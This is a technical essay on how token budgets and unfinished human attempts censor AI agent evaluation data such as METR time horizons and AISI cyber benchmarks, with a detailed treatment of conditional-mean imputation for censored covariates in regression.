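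In the worst case, every capped run would have earned full marks with more time, and the overall mean would rise by 3.8% of 79.3 points, or about 3 points. In the hardest tier, the same calculation adds 6.3 points to a mean of 6.6. The cap therefore can't have had much effect on the overall score, but it could in principle have nearly halved the score on the hardest tasks.

Sun and colleagues also left timeouts out of their breakdown of why agents fail, arguing that a timeout reflects the environment and not the agent's reasoning. This is again complete-case analysis, and the breakdown is unbiased only if the timed-out runs would have failed for the same mix of reasons as the others.

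### The same model at two budgets

McFadyen and colleagues gave six frontier models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets than evaluators usually allow and counted the successes that came after the usual stopping point.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
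| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their budgets less than doubled. On HealthBench, even a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. These numbers come from long runs that the researchers divided afterwards, and an agent told it had only a million tokens might have used them differently.

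Cybersecurity tasks have shown larger effects. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. Every agent system kept improving, but at the largest budgets, using the extra tokens for independent attempts would have helped more.

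Some agents that run out of tokens would not benefit from more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes a model that regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made a negligible difference, so most of its cut-off runs probably had little chance of succeeding. An agent with a high share of cut-off runs may be more capable than its score suggests, but the share alone isn't evidence that it is. AISI also cautions, based on METR's results, that gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

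Time horizons are especially sensitive to budgets because agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1. The institute compared 80% horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. If tokens had been the only constraint, a budget 20 times as large should have let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The increases were only six- and sevenfold, so other factors also limited these agents.

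The 14-hour estimate is shaky. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described these tasks, the longest of which took 12 hours. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons. The later estimates come from a logistic fit with a penalty on extreme values, which keeps the horizon finite even when a model passes nearly everything. The penalty therefore partly determines how far past 12 hours the estimate falls.

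### Predicting how long a run will take

Running every agent to the end is expensive, so Lotan and colleagues ask how to learn from budget-limited runs without assuming that cut-off runs resemble finished ones. Before each task, their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound U on the number of interactions the agent will need. The bound should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%.

If the evaluator stops a run before U, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Counting all such runs as misses makes later bounds too high, and ignoring them makes later bounds too low. PROBE chooses at random which runs to follow to U. If it follows a run with probability 1/4, each observed miss counts as four, to account for misses in the runs it didn't follow. The weighted count is right on average because the random choice doesn't depend on how the run would have gone.

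This weighting is noisy, since a single miss can count as four or ten. PROBE therefore adds a model's guess about the runs it didn't follow, and subtracts a matching correction from those it did. The guess and the correction cancel on average even when the model is wrong, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as simply filling in the model's guess could. On software, document-retrieval and instruction-following tasks, Lotan and colleagues found that PROBE got closer to the target coverage, with tighter bounds, than weighting alone.

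The method doesn't solve the problem of runs that would never succeed. If an agent would never solve 20% of its tasks, no finite bound can hold for 90% of them. But evaluators can easily apply the idea of continuing a random sample to benchmarks. If they can't extend every cut-off run, they could extend a random quarter of them and use those to estimate what a larger budget would have added.

### The half-life debate

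Knowing how an agent's chances of success change during a task would help in estimating what a cut-off run would have done. Several analysts have tried to infer this from METR's success curves using the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among cases where it hasn't occurred yet. Here the event is a fatal mistake rather than a success, and they measure time in the minutes a person would need. An agent completes a task if it reaches the end without a fatal mistake.

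Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces the debate. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard explained METR's data well. Each agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 19 minutes.

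Later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ below 1 means a declining one. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord revised his view, concluding that hazards systematically decline as a task goes on, as if agents became less likely to fail once they had survived the early part.

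Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate falls by 29% between zero and one hour, but by only 9% between eight and nine hours. By then the hard tasks contribute almost no successes, and the curve mostly reflects the easy ones. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that the hazard declines.

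Zhao proves that this problem arises whenever the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less, because tasks that each have a constant hazard could have produced the curve, and so could tasks with rising hazards. The slope is that low whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a β of about 1, is almost exactly at this threshold.

Repeated runs of the same task help test whether hazards change within tasks. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.5² and 0.917², or 0.545. This is also the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances always match when hazards are constant, because two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long. If hazards rise within tasks, two short runs are safer than one long run. If hazards fall, two short runs are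 riskier. Zhao's test compares these probabilities, assuming that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

Zhao found no evidence of declining hazards in METR's data. In the original release, the 95% intervals for all five frontier models lay entirely in the range that indicates rising hazards, as did nine of the ten intervals in the current suite. But when Zhao kept only the current tasks whose lengths come from timed human attempts, none of the ten intervals was clearly in that range.

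The test also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model also did worse on those steps when the task was longer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from METR's software tasks, so this doesn't prove that the assumption fails there. But an apparently rising hazard could simply reflect longer tasks being harder from the start.

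Neither Ord's half-life nor the revision is well enough established to predict how an unfinished run would have ended. METR's curves show only how runs ended, plotted against the time humans take to do the task. Zhao suggests that evaluators also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, which would give direct evidence of where agents fail.

### How budgets change the slope

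Let x be a model's release date, and suppose that the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon without any budget would be a + bx, so that b is the number of doublings per year. If the budget lowers the measured horizon by d doublings, ordinary least squares through the measured values gives a slope of

b − Cov(x, d) / Var(x).

A loss that is the same for every model lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope is too low if the loss grows with release date, and too high if it shrinks. In the following example, the true horizon quadruples every year. Under a fixed budget, the first model loses nothing, and the loss grows by half a doubling with each later model. In the last column, evaluators start with a tight budget and loosen it every year.

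| Year | Horizon without a limit | Same budget throughout | Budget that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 21 minutes |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 22.6 hours | 64 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 8 months | 4.8 months |

AISI's results resemble the fixed-budget column. AISI found that the frontier trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, for a longer period ending in February 2026. A slope 60% steeper than that would mean a doubling every 2.9 months.

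However, the loss grows only if the tasks within a model's ability lengthen faster than its use of tokens becomes more efficient. A model that needs half as many tokens for the same work can get further on the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, so a fixed limit would hardly affect the trend.

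AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare models over time and still measure a horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Removing the cap would prevent runs from being cut off by the token limit, but it would also leave more models at the test's ceiling, where their horizons can't be measured.

Budgets that grow over time have the opposite effect. On FrontierMath, evaluators first allowed 100,000 tokens and later a million, and McFadyen and colleagues went to 10 million. The last increase alone raised the same models' scores by nearly 12 percentage points. Comparing an old model's score at a million tokens with a new model's at 10 million would count some of that gain as progress. METR's check on each model's token budget should keep the loss from token limits small, but a budget that is enough for one model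 may not be enough for the next. Comparing models at the same budget avoids counting a budget increase as progress, and it shows that much of the progress is real. At a constant 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in AISI's 32-step network attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

A comparison can also be fair if the token budget grows with the length of the task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. Redwood would attribute better performance to extra spending only if that spending rises relative to what a person would cost for the same task. An evaluator who took this view could give a 16-hour task 16 times the budget of a one-hour task, and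 runs on long tasks would no longer be the first to reach the limit. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without spending a larger share of the human cost, though it illustrates the argument with invented data.

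## How conditional-mean imputation works

When nobody can repeat a measurement under a looser limit, the analyst has only the bound. Conditional-mean imputation replaces that bound with an average. If a programmer was still working at the eight-hour limit, the analyst enters the average time for people like her who take longer than eight hours, then fits the regression as if every time had been measured.

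### The formula

Let X be the true value, C the bound, Z the other variables in the regression, and S(t | Z) the survival function, which gives the probability that X exceeds t given Z. Conditional-mean imputation replaces a censored value with C plus the average amount by which X exceeds C, given Z and X > C.

To find that average, take everyone who works past C, count how many are still working in each extra hour, and add up the counts. This gives the total number of extra hours, and dividing by the number of people who passed C gives the average. The share of them still working at a later time t is S(t | Z) / S(C | Z), so the average excess is the area under this ratio from C onwards:

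E[X | X > C, Z] = C + (∫ from C to ∞ of S(t | Z) dt) / S(C | Z).

Suppose completion times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 hours, so that S(t) = e^(−t/4), and one programmer stops at 8 hours without finishing. The probability of taking longer than 8 hours is S(8) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, and the area under S(t) beyond 8 hours is 4e^(−2) ≈ 0.541. Dividing the area by the probability gives an expected excess of 4 hours, so the analyst fills in 12 hours. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so the expected excess is 4 hours whatever the bound.

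Suppose the longest time in the data is 10 hours and the analyst adds up the area only that far. The area between 8 and 10 hours is 0.213, the average excess is 1.57 hours, and the filled-in value is about 9.6 hours. Under the true curve, 61% of the people who pass 8 hours also pass 10, but the analyst's calculation counts all of them as finishing at exactly 10.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a known solution:

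E[X | X > C] = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (C − μ) / σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Suppose the base-2 logarithm of task length in hours has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the median task takes two hours. A bound of eight hours is 3 on this scale, so a = 1. The ratio φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)) is then 1.525, and the filled-in logarithm is 1 + 2 × 1.525 = 4.05, or 16.6 hours. Averaging the hours for tasks longer than eight hours gives 21.4 hours. A regression that uses the logarithm of task length, as METR's does, needs the average of the logarithms.

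### From data to a filled-in value

Nobody knows the survival function in advance, so the analyst first has to estimate it. Take six programmers who have different amounts of time available. Five finish, after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours, and the sixth has to leave after 3 hours. The Kaplan–Meier curve drops to 0.83, 0.67, 0.44, 0.22 and finally 0 at the five finishing times. Beyond 3 hours, the area under it is

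0.67 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 + 0.22 × 4 = 2.44.

Dividing by S(3) = 0.67 gives 3.67 extra hours, so the analyst fills in 3 + 3.67 = 6.67 hours for the sixth programmer. This is the average of 4, 6 and 10, the times of the three people who finished after the 3-hour mark.

If the slowest programmer had still been working at ten hours, the curve would have stopped at 0.22 without reaching zero. The same sum would give 6.67 hours for the person who left early, which would be too low. For the slowest programmer it would give 10 hours, the bound itself, because there is no curve beyond that point.

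Real applications also have to allow for differences between people. Most use the Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, which assumes that each variable multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. If λ is the logarithm of that factor, then

S(t | Z) = S₀(t)^exp(λZ),

where S₀ is the curve for someone with Z = 0. Suppose 16% of experts are still working at eight hours, and novices finish at half the experts' rate. The exponent for novices is then one half, and 40% of them are still working at eight hours. Software estimates λ first. Breslow's estimator then builds S₀ as a series of steps, one for each person who finishes. The size of each step depends on how many people are still working and how fast the model expects them to be. The alternative is a parametric model, which assumes that the whole curve has a particular shape, such as the exponential, and estimates only its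 parameters.

The analyst then integrates the curve from each person's bound, using that person's Z, and replaces the bound with the result. Finally, the analyst regresses Y on Z and the completed X by ordinary least squares.

### Wrong formulas and a missing tail

According to Lotspeich and Garcia (2023), in *Extrapolation Before Imputation Reduces Bias When Imputing Censored Covariates*, the formula first appeared for randomly right-censored explanatory variables in 2017. Atem, Betensky and colleagues had developed it for a study of mothers' dementia and amyloid in their children. Atem, Matsouaka and Zimmern (2019) extended it to regressions whose outcome is a survival time, in *Cox regression model with randomly censored covariates*. Atem also worked on an extension that assumes no particular distribution for X, described in *Improved conditional imputation for linear regression with a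 randomly censored predictor* (2019).

In an early comparison, *Linear regression model with a randomly censored predictor*, Atem and Matsouaka (2017) generated 2,000 datasets of 100 people and another 2,000 of 500. The outcome was Y = 1 + 0.5X + ε, with standard normal noise. X followed Weibull distributions, the family of curves S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ) from the half-life debate, and random limits censored 20% or 40% of its values. The next table shows the results for the most skewed distribution, with 40% censoring and 500 people.

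| Method | Average slope (true value 0.50) | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| All values known | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Complete-case analysis | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Conditional-mean imputation | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Maximum likelihood, wrongly assuming a normal X | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Imputation overestimated the slope by 12%, but its estimates varied only half as much as those from complete-case analysis. On a single dataset, imputation would usually have come closer to the true slope.

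In 2021, Lotspeich and two colleagues set out to write software for the method and found that the formulas in the three papers by Atem and coauthors from 2017 and 2019 were not equivalent. None gave the correct conditional mean. In several simulations by Lotspeich's group, using a wrong formula seriously biased the slope of a simple linear regression.

The corrected formula did not fix a second error. Existing software computed the area under the survival curve only up to the largest value in the data, as in the calculation that gave 9.6 hours instead of 12. Lotspeich and Garcia point out that Lotspeich's own earlier correction had this error, as did the papers by Atem and colleagues. More accurate numerical integration doesn't help, because Breslow's estimator gives no estimate beyond the largest uncensored value.

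Lotspeich and Garcia considered four ways to continue the curve:

- Keeping it at its last height forever makes the area infinite.
- Dropping it to zero straight away repeats the old error.
- An exponential curve can start where the estimate ends.
- A Weibull curve can do the same, with an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall.

The Weibull extension did best in their simulations, which used samples of 100 to 2,000 people, a binary Z, and a Weibull X whose scale doubled when Z was 1. The outcome was Y = 1 + 0.5X + 0.25Z + noise. Random limits drawn from an exponential distribution censored about 17%, 49% or 82% of the X values, and each setting had 1,000 replications. The table gives the percentage bias in both coefficients for the smallest and largest samples.

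| Censored | People | Slope of X, tail cut off | Slope of X, Weibull tail | Coefficient of Z, tail cut off | Coefficient of Z, Weibull tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100 | −4% | −4% | +25% | +1% |
| 17% | 2,000 | −20% | −3% | +31% | 0% |
| 49% | 100 | +25% | +18% | +47% | +7% |
| 49% | 2,000 | −6% | +4% | +50% | +1% |
| 82% | 100 | +200% | −44% | +57% | −10% |
| 82% | 2,000 | +117% | +23% | +58% | +2% |

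The 200% figure in the paper's abstract comes from the smallest samples with the heaviest censoring, where only about 18 people had a known X. With the Weibull tail, the bias in the slope of X was at most about 4%, 18% and 44% at the three levels of censoring.

The comparison is less one-sided at moderate censoring. With 49% of values censored and 1,000 people, cutting off the tail left almost no bias in the slope of X, while extending it left a bias of 8%. But cutting off the tail also made the coefficient of Z 49% too high. People with Z = 1 had longer true times, so the cut shortened their filled-in values more, and part of the effect of X was attributed to Z.

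The Weibull extension also had an advantage in these simulations because X followed a Weibull distribution. Lotspeich and Garcia therefore repeated them with a log-normal X. The bias in the slope was at most 4% with the extended tail and 16% without it. Cutting the tail did less harm than in the Weibull simulations because the largest observed values came closer to the true maximum.

The researchers applied their method to the PREDICT-HD study, which followed 970 people with the gene for Huntington's disease. By their last visit, 75% of them had no diagnosis. The latest diagnosis came 11.4 years after entry, when the estimated curve was still at 0.89, so nearly all of the area under the curve came from the Weibull extension, which the researchers cut off at 60 years. They used the results to choose 200 candidates for a hypothetical drug trial, and on average the old and new methods agreed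 on 158 of them. The true diagnosis dates are unknown, so we can't tell which method's list was better.

A parametric model avoids the join between two curves because it covers the whole range from the start. Lotspeich and Alt (2025), in *Improved Computational Efficiency and Stability When Imputing Censored Covariates*, derive exact solutions for five distributions. For a log-normal X, where log X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the filled-in value is

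exp(μ + σ²/2) × (1 − Φ(a − σ)) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (log C − μ) / σ.

This formula gave the figure of 21.4 hours above. To test the effect of assuming the wrong distribution, Lotspeich and Alt simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people with a log-normal X, about half of its values censored, and a true slope of 0.5. Assuming the right distribution gave a slope within 1% of the truth. A log-logistic curve, which has a similar shape but a heavier tail, made the slope 5% too low, and a Weibull curve made it 8% too high. An exponential curve made it 47% too low. Its constant hazard doesn't suit times that cluster around a typical value, and it filled in values that were much too long.

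### Why the slope can survive imputation

A filled-in value is almost always wrong for the individual case. It can nevertheless leave the regression slope unbiased in large samples, which statisticians call consistency. Suppose the true relationship is

Y = α + βX + γZ + ε,

and write m for the filled-in value, or for X itself where X is known. If r = X − m is the error from filling in, then

Y = α + βm + γZ + (βr + ε).

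This is the same regression with m in place of X and a noisier error term. Least squares recovers β and γ if the term in brackets averages zero at every combination of m and Z. The filling-in error r averages zero there because m is the average of X over all cases with the same bound and Z. The original noise ε also averages zero there if the bound has no further connection to the outcome once X and Z are known.

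Suppose three programmers would need 9, 11 and 16 hours, all three stop at 8, and the analyst fills in their average, 12, for each. If the outcome follows Y = 100 − 5X, their outcomes are 55, 45 and 20. These average 40, which is the line's value at 12 hours, so the three points scatter vertically around the line without shifting it up or down.

Ordinary measurement error, such as that from a bad stopwatch, adds noise to the true time, so the longest recorded times are partly long by accident and the fitted slope is too shallow. With imputation, by contrast, the noise is the difference between the true time and the filled-in average, and this difference is unrelated to the average.

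The error r has to average zero on the scale the regression uses. If that scale is logarithmic, filling in the logarithm of an average number of hours would make r negative on average.

Lotspeich and Garcia credit the formal proof that the method is consistent for linear regression to Bernhardt, Wang and Zhang (2015), in *Statistical Methods for Generalized Linear Models with Covariates Subject to Detection Limits*. The proof assumes that the survival function and the integral are both correct. In the simulations with 82% censoring, extending the tail gave a bias of −5% with 500 people and +23% with 2,000, so a method that is consistent in theory can still be considerably biased in samples of that size.

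### What breaks the argument

A wrong tail makes the filled-in values too high or too low, so r no longer averages zero. Leaving a relevant variable out of the survival model has a similar effect. Suppose half the people are experts, who need 2 hours on average, and half are novices, who need 6, with exponential times in both groups. For someone who stops at 8 hours, the right value is 10 hours for an expert and 14 for a novice. An analyst who ignores expertise will fill in 13.7 hours for both, which is 3.7 hours too long for the expert, because nearly everyone still working at 8 hours is a novice. If expertise is also in the final regression, its coefficient will absorb some of the error.

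When imputation fills in single averages, the survival model should leave out the outcome Y, even though Y is evidence about X. Including Y would make the filled-in value m depend on Y and therefore on the noise ε, but the argument holds only if m and ε are unrelated. In the extreme case where every value of X is missing and X has a correlation of 0.7 with Y, averages based on Y lie on a line about twice as steep as the true one. Models used to fill in random draws instead of averages should include the outcome, so advice about one kind of imputation can be wrong for the other.

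Informative censoring is harder to repair because it depends on something the analyst hasn't recorded. With the exponential curve from the first example, someone who leaves after 2 hours gets a filled-in time of 6 hours. If people tend to leave because they are stuck, and would have needed 15 hours on average, the filled-in times are on average 9 hours too short. Because the slowest people leave the data early, the estimated survival curve is also wrong, which affects the values filled in for everyone else.

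Atem and Matsouaka tested one form of this problem by letting the distribution of the limits depend on whether Y was above 1.02. They found little bias, but the dependence they tested was weak. The two distributions had the same scale parameter, and their shape parameters were 2.25 and 2.5, so the limits were distributed almost identically for people with high and low outcomes. Even complete-case analysis, which this kind of dependence should also bias, gave estimates within about 3% of the true slope.

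With a logistic outcome model, imputation biases the fit even when the filled-in values are exact conditional means. In the linear example, the three programmers' average outcome equaled the outcome at their average time, but this does not hold for a curve. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and the success curve p = 4 / (4 + t), and a task with a bound of "at least 8 hours" is equally likely to take people 8 hours or 128. The agent's chance of success is 33% at 8 hours and 3% at 128, which averages 18%. Averaging the logarithms of the two lengths gives 32 hours, where the curve predicts only 11%. A logistic regression fitted to many such tasks will distort the curve to fit the extra successes.

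Bernhardt and colleagues proved that conditional-mean imputation often gives inconsistent estimates in generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. It can also bias the coefficients of other variables. According to *Imputation of missing covariate in randomized controlled trials with a continuous outcome*, replacing a strong predictor with its average pulls the estimated treatment effect towards zero in logistic and Cox models, even if treatment is unrelated to that predictor. Inconsistent estimates may still be usable. Atem and colleagues reported good bias reduction when they used imputed values in a Cox model, but their evidence comes from simulations and covers only the settings they tried.

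### Standard errors

Even when the slope is right, the standard error that ordinary regression software reports is generally wrong. The software treats the imputed 12 hours as a measurement, so it leaves out two sources of uncertainty.

Conditional-mean imputation removes the scatter of the true values around the filled-in one. Suppose X is exponential with a mean of 4 hours, observation stops at 8 hours, and Y = 0.5X plus noise with a variance of 1. Every time above 8 hours is replaced with the conditional mean, 12. The true times behind that 12 have a variance of 16, which adds 0.5² × 16 = 4 to the variance of Y. The filled-in points then have five times the noise variance of the others, and they sit at the far end of the line, where they most influence its slope. Ordinary least squares assumes that all points have the same noise variance, so the software understates the standard error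 of the slope. In this example, the true standard error is about 50% larger than the reported one.

A robust "sandwich" standard error, which lets the noise vary from point to point, corrects for this. Lotspeich and Garcia used one for the Huntington's data. This standard error does not account for the second source of uncertainty, the estimated survival curve. If the estimated mean time is half an hour too long, every filled-in value is too long, and the errors don't cancel. To include this uncertainty, the analyst can resample the people in the dataset many times and repeat the whole procedure on each sample, starting with estimating the survival curve. The distribution-free method in *Improved conditional imputation for linear regression with a randomly censored predictor* uses resampling for this reason.

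How much this matters depends on the data. In the simulations by Lotspeich and Alt, the ordinary standard error after single imputation averaged 0.074, while the actual standard deviation of the estimates was 0.076. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope 94% of the time. But X explained only about 8% of the variation in Y in those simulations, so errors in X added little noise. They would add much more in data where X strongly predicts Y, as human task length strongly predicts an agent's success.

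Correcting the standard error cannot make up for assuming the wrong distribution. When Lotspeich and Alt assumed exponential times, their estimates were more precise than under any other assumption they tried, but only one confidence interval in a thousand contained the true slope.

### A ceiling that applies to everyone

All the simulations above used random limits. If one programmer has to leave after 3 hours and another can stay for 20, the second person's time helps estimate what the first would have needed. A fixed ceiling removes this information, because we don't know anyone's time beyond it.

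If an office closes after eight hours, the largest value in the data is 8. Integrating from 8 only up to that largest value covers a range of zero width, so the analyst fills in 8 hours for everyone who was still working, which treats the bound as a measurement. Any higher imputed value comes entirely from the assumed shape of the tail.

The next table compares three curves that a simple summary of the data would not distinguish. Each has a median of 2.8 hours, with 13.5% of people beyond the eight-hour ceiling. The last column gives the slope of a linear regression fitted to a very large sample if the true distribution were exponential.

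| Assumed tail above 8 hours | Filled-in value | Estimated slope as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone finishes at 8 hours) | 8 hours | 135% |
| Exponential | 12 hours | 100% |
| Log-normal | 14.5 hours | 83% |
| Log-logistic | 19.8 hours | 59% |

The filled-in points are at the far end of the line, so the slope is too steep if they are placed too close and too shallow if they are placed too far away. Lotspeich and Alt note that a log-logistic curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less has no finite conditional mean.

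Choosing the curve that best fits the data solves only part of the problem. Lotspeich and Alt used two standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, and picked the right distribution in 98% of 1,000 simulated datasets. But their limits were random, so they could observe some long times. Below eight hours, the log-normal and log-logistic curves in the table never differ by much more than one percentage point, so a hundred timings would rarely be enough to tell them apart, even though their filled-in values differ by more than five hours.

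Lotspeich and Alt also applied their method to 2,218 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 45% of whom had not developed high blood pressure by the end of their follow-up. Follow-up lasted at most 25 years, but with the log-normal distribution, which fit best, the median filled-in time for the undiagnosed was 42.5 years.

Another of their formulas shows why small errors matter so much. The area beyond the bound equals the overall mean of X minus the area below the bound, so

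E[X | X > C] = C + (E[X] − ∫ from 0 to C of S(t) dt) / S(C).

With a fixed ceiling, the data can provide every term on the right-hand side except the overall mean. In the exponential example, that mean is 4 hours and the filled-in value is 12. If the analyst overestimates the mean by 10%, at 4.4 hours, the extra 0.4 is divided by 0.135, and the filled-in value rises by three hours to 15.

In a linear regression, the analyst can avoid modeling the tail. *Linear regression with an independent variable*, a 2010 paper on detection limits, describes two groups that each replaced all the censored values with a single constant. One group used the expected value beyond the limit, and the other used the average of the observed values. Both obtained consistent slopes. The second approach works because, with one explanatory variable, a point at the average of X doesn't affect the slope, so the slope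 is the same as in complete-case analysis. Atem and Matsouaka call this kind of substitution biased, but in their simulations its bias matched that of complete-case analysis almost exactly.

*Semiparametric approach to regression with a covariate subject to a detection limit* notes that complete-case analysis also remains valid for logistic regression with a fixed limit on X. Imputation adds precision but requires an assumption about the tail, and with a fixed ceiling the data can hardly test that assumption.

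The outcomes can be used as a partial check on the filled-in values. In the example with Y = 100 − 5X, the censored programmers have an average outcome of 40, and the line through the data for people who finished reaches 40 at 12 hours. An analyst who had filled in 19.8 hours could notice the error because the line predicts an outcome of 1 there, far below 40. This check assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond eight hours, where nobody has observed X.

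## Human completion times with failed and timed-out attempts

METR's success curve relates AI success on a task to how long the task takes people, but many of the people METR timed never finished. Each time horizon therefore depends partly on how METR treats those unfinished attempts.

### How METR times people

Most of the people METR times are contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revision of METR's original paper, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR pays them for up to eight hours per task, plus the bonuses for success and speed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who wrote one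 of the tasks, describes eight hours as the effective cut-off in most cases. Contractors could also drop tasks if they were making no progress.

Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task gets about four attempts. More attempts would be expensive, and a METR researcher replied to the contributor's post that METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people.

For RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems, METR fixes the time and measures the score instead. Everyone gets eight hours, and METR records each task's length as eight hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This design avoids censored times, but it only suits tasks where a partial solution earns a meaningful score.

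If nobody succeeds at a task, or nobody tries it, a researcher estimates its length from informal test runs and similar tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26.

The contributor's own task shows how unreliable an estimate can be. No contractor completed it under METR's conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but distrusts the incentive, and notes that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

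### Why METR leaves failures out

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for averaging only the successes. The practical one is that METR would need many more attempts per task to estimate how people's chance of success rises with time. The other is that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

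In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR acknowledges that survival analysis, which would treat failed attempts as lower bounds, would make its task lengths longer. Whether METR should use survival analysis is disputed, and the answer depends on whether the censoring is informative, which in turn depends on why people stopped.

Interruptions are the easiest case because they are unrelated to the task, which makes the censoring noninformative. Dropping the interrupted attempts still causes bias, however. Suppose half of all contractors would need 2 hours for a task and half would need 6, and everyone has a 10% chance of an interruption in each hour. Then 81% of the fast group and 53% of the slow group finish, and the geometric mean of the successful times is 3.1 hours, compared with a true figure of 3.5. Long attempts are exposed to interruptions for longer, so the successes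 are a biased sample even though the interruptions are random. If METR is right that many failures had irrelevant causes, that is a reason to treat them as censored times rather than discard them.

METR has a better case for excluding people who lacked the required expertise, because it defines task length as the time a skilled person needs. But it has to identify those people by something other than their failure. Otherwise it will exclude the slowest attempts at any hard task by assuming that the people who made them were unqualified.

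If people quit because they were stuck, even a standard survival analysis would make the task too short, because it assumes noninformative censoring.

Kwa and colleagues accept that their method biases task lengths downward, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeed. They conclude that they may be underestimating how fast models improve. They also fitted METR's success curve to the contractors and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight hours. They consider this figure artificially low, mostly because of the incentives.

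*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these human success rates, though imperfect, are a better baseline than a fixed 50%, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. That is reasonable, but if contractors quit to earn more elsewhere, their success rate partly reflects how METR paid them, and a model could exceed it without matching a motivated professional.

### One task under three treatments

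Suppose three people attempt a task. Two finish, after 2 and 4 hours, and the third is still working at the eight-hour limit.

If the analyst drops the timeout, as METR does, the task's length is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours. If the analyst records it as 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

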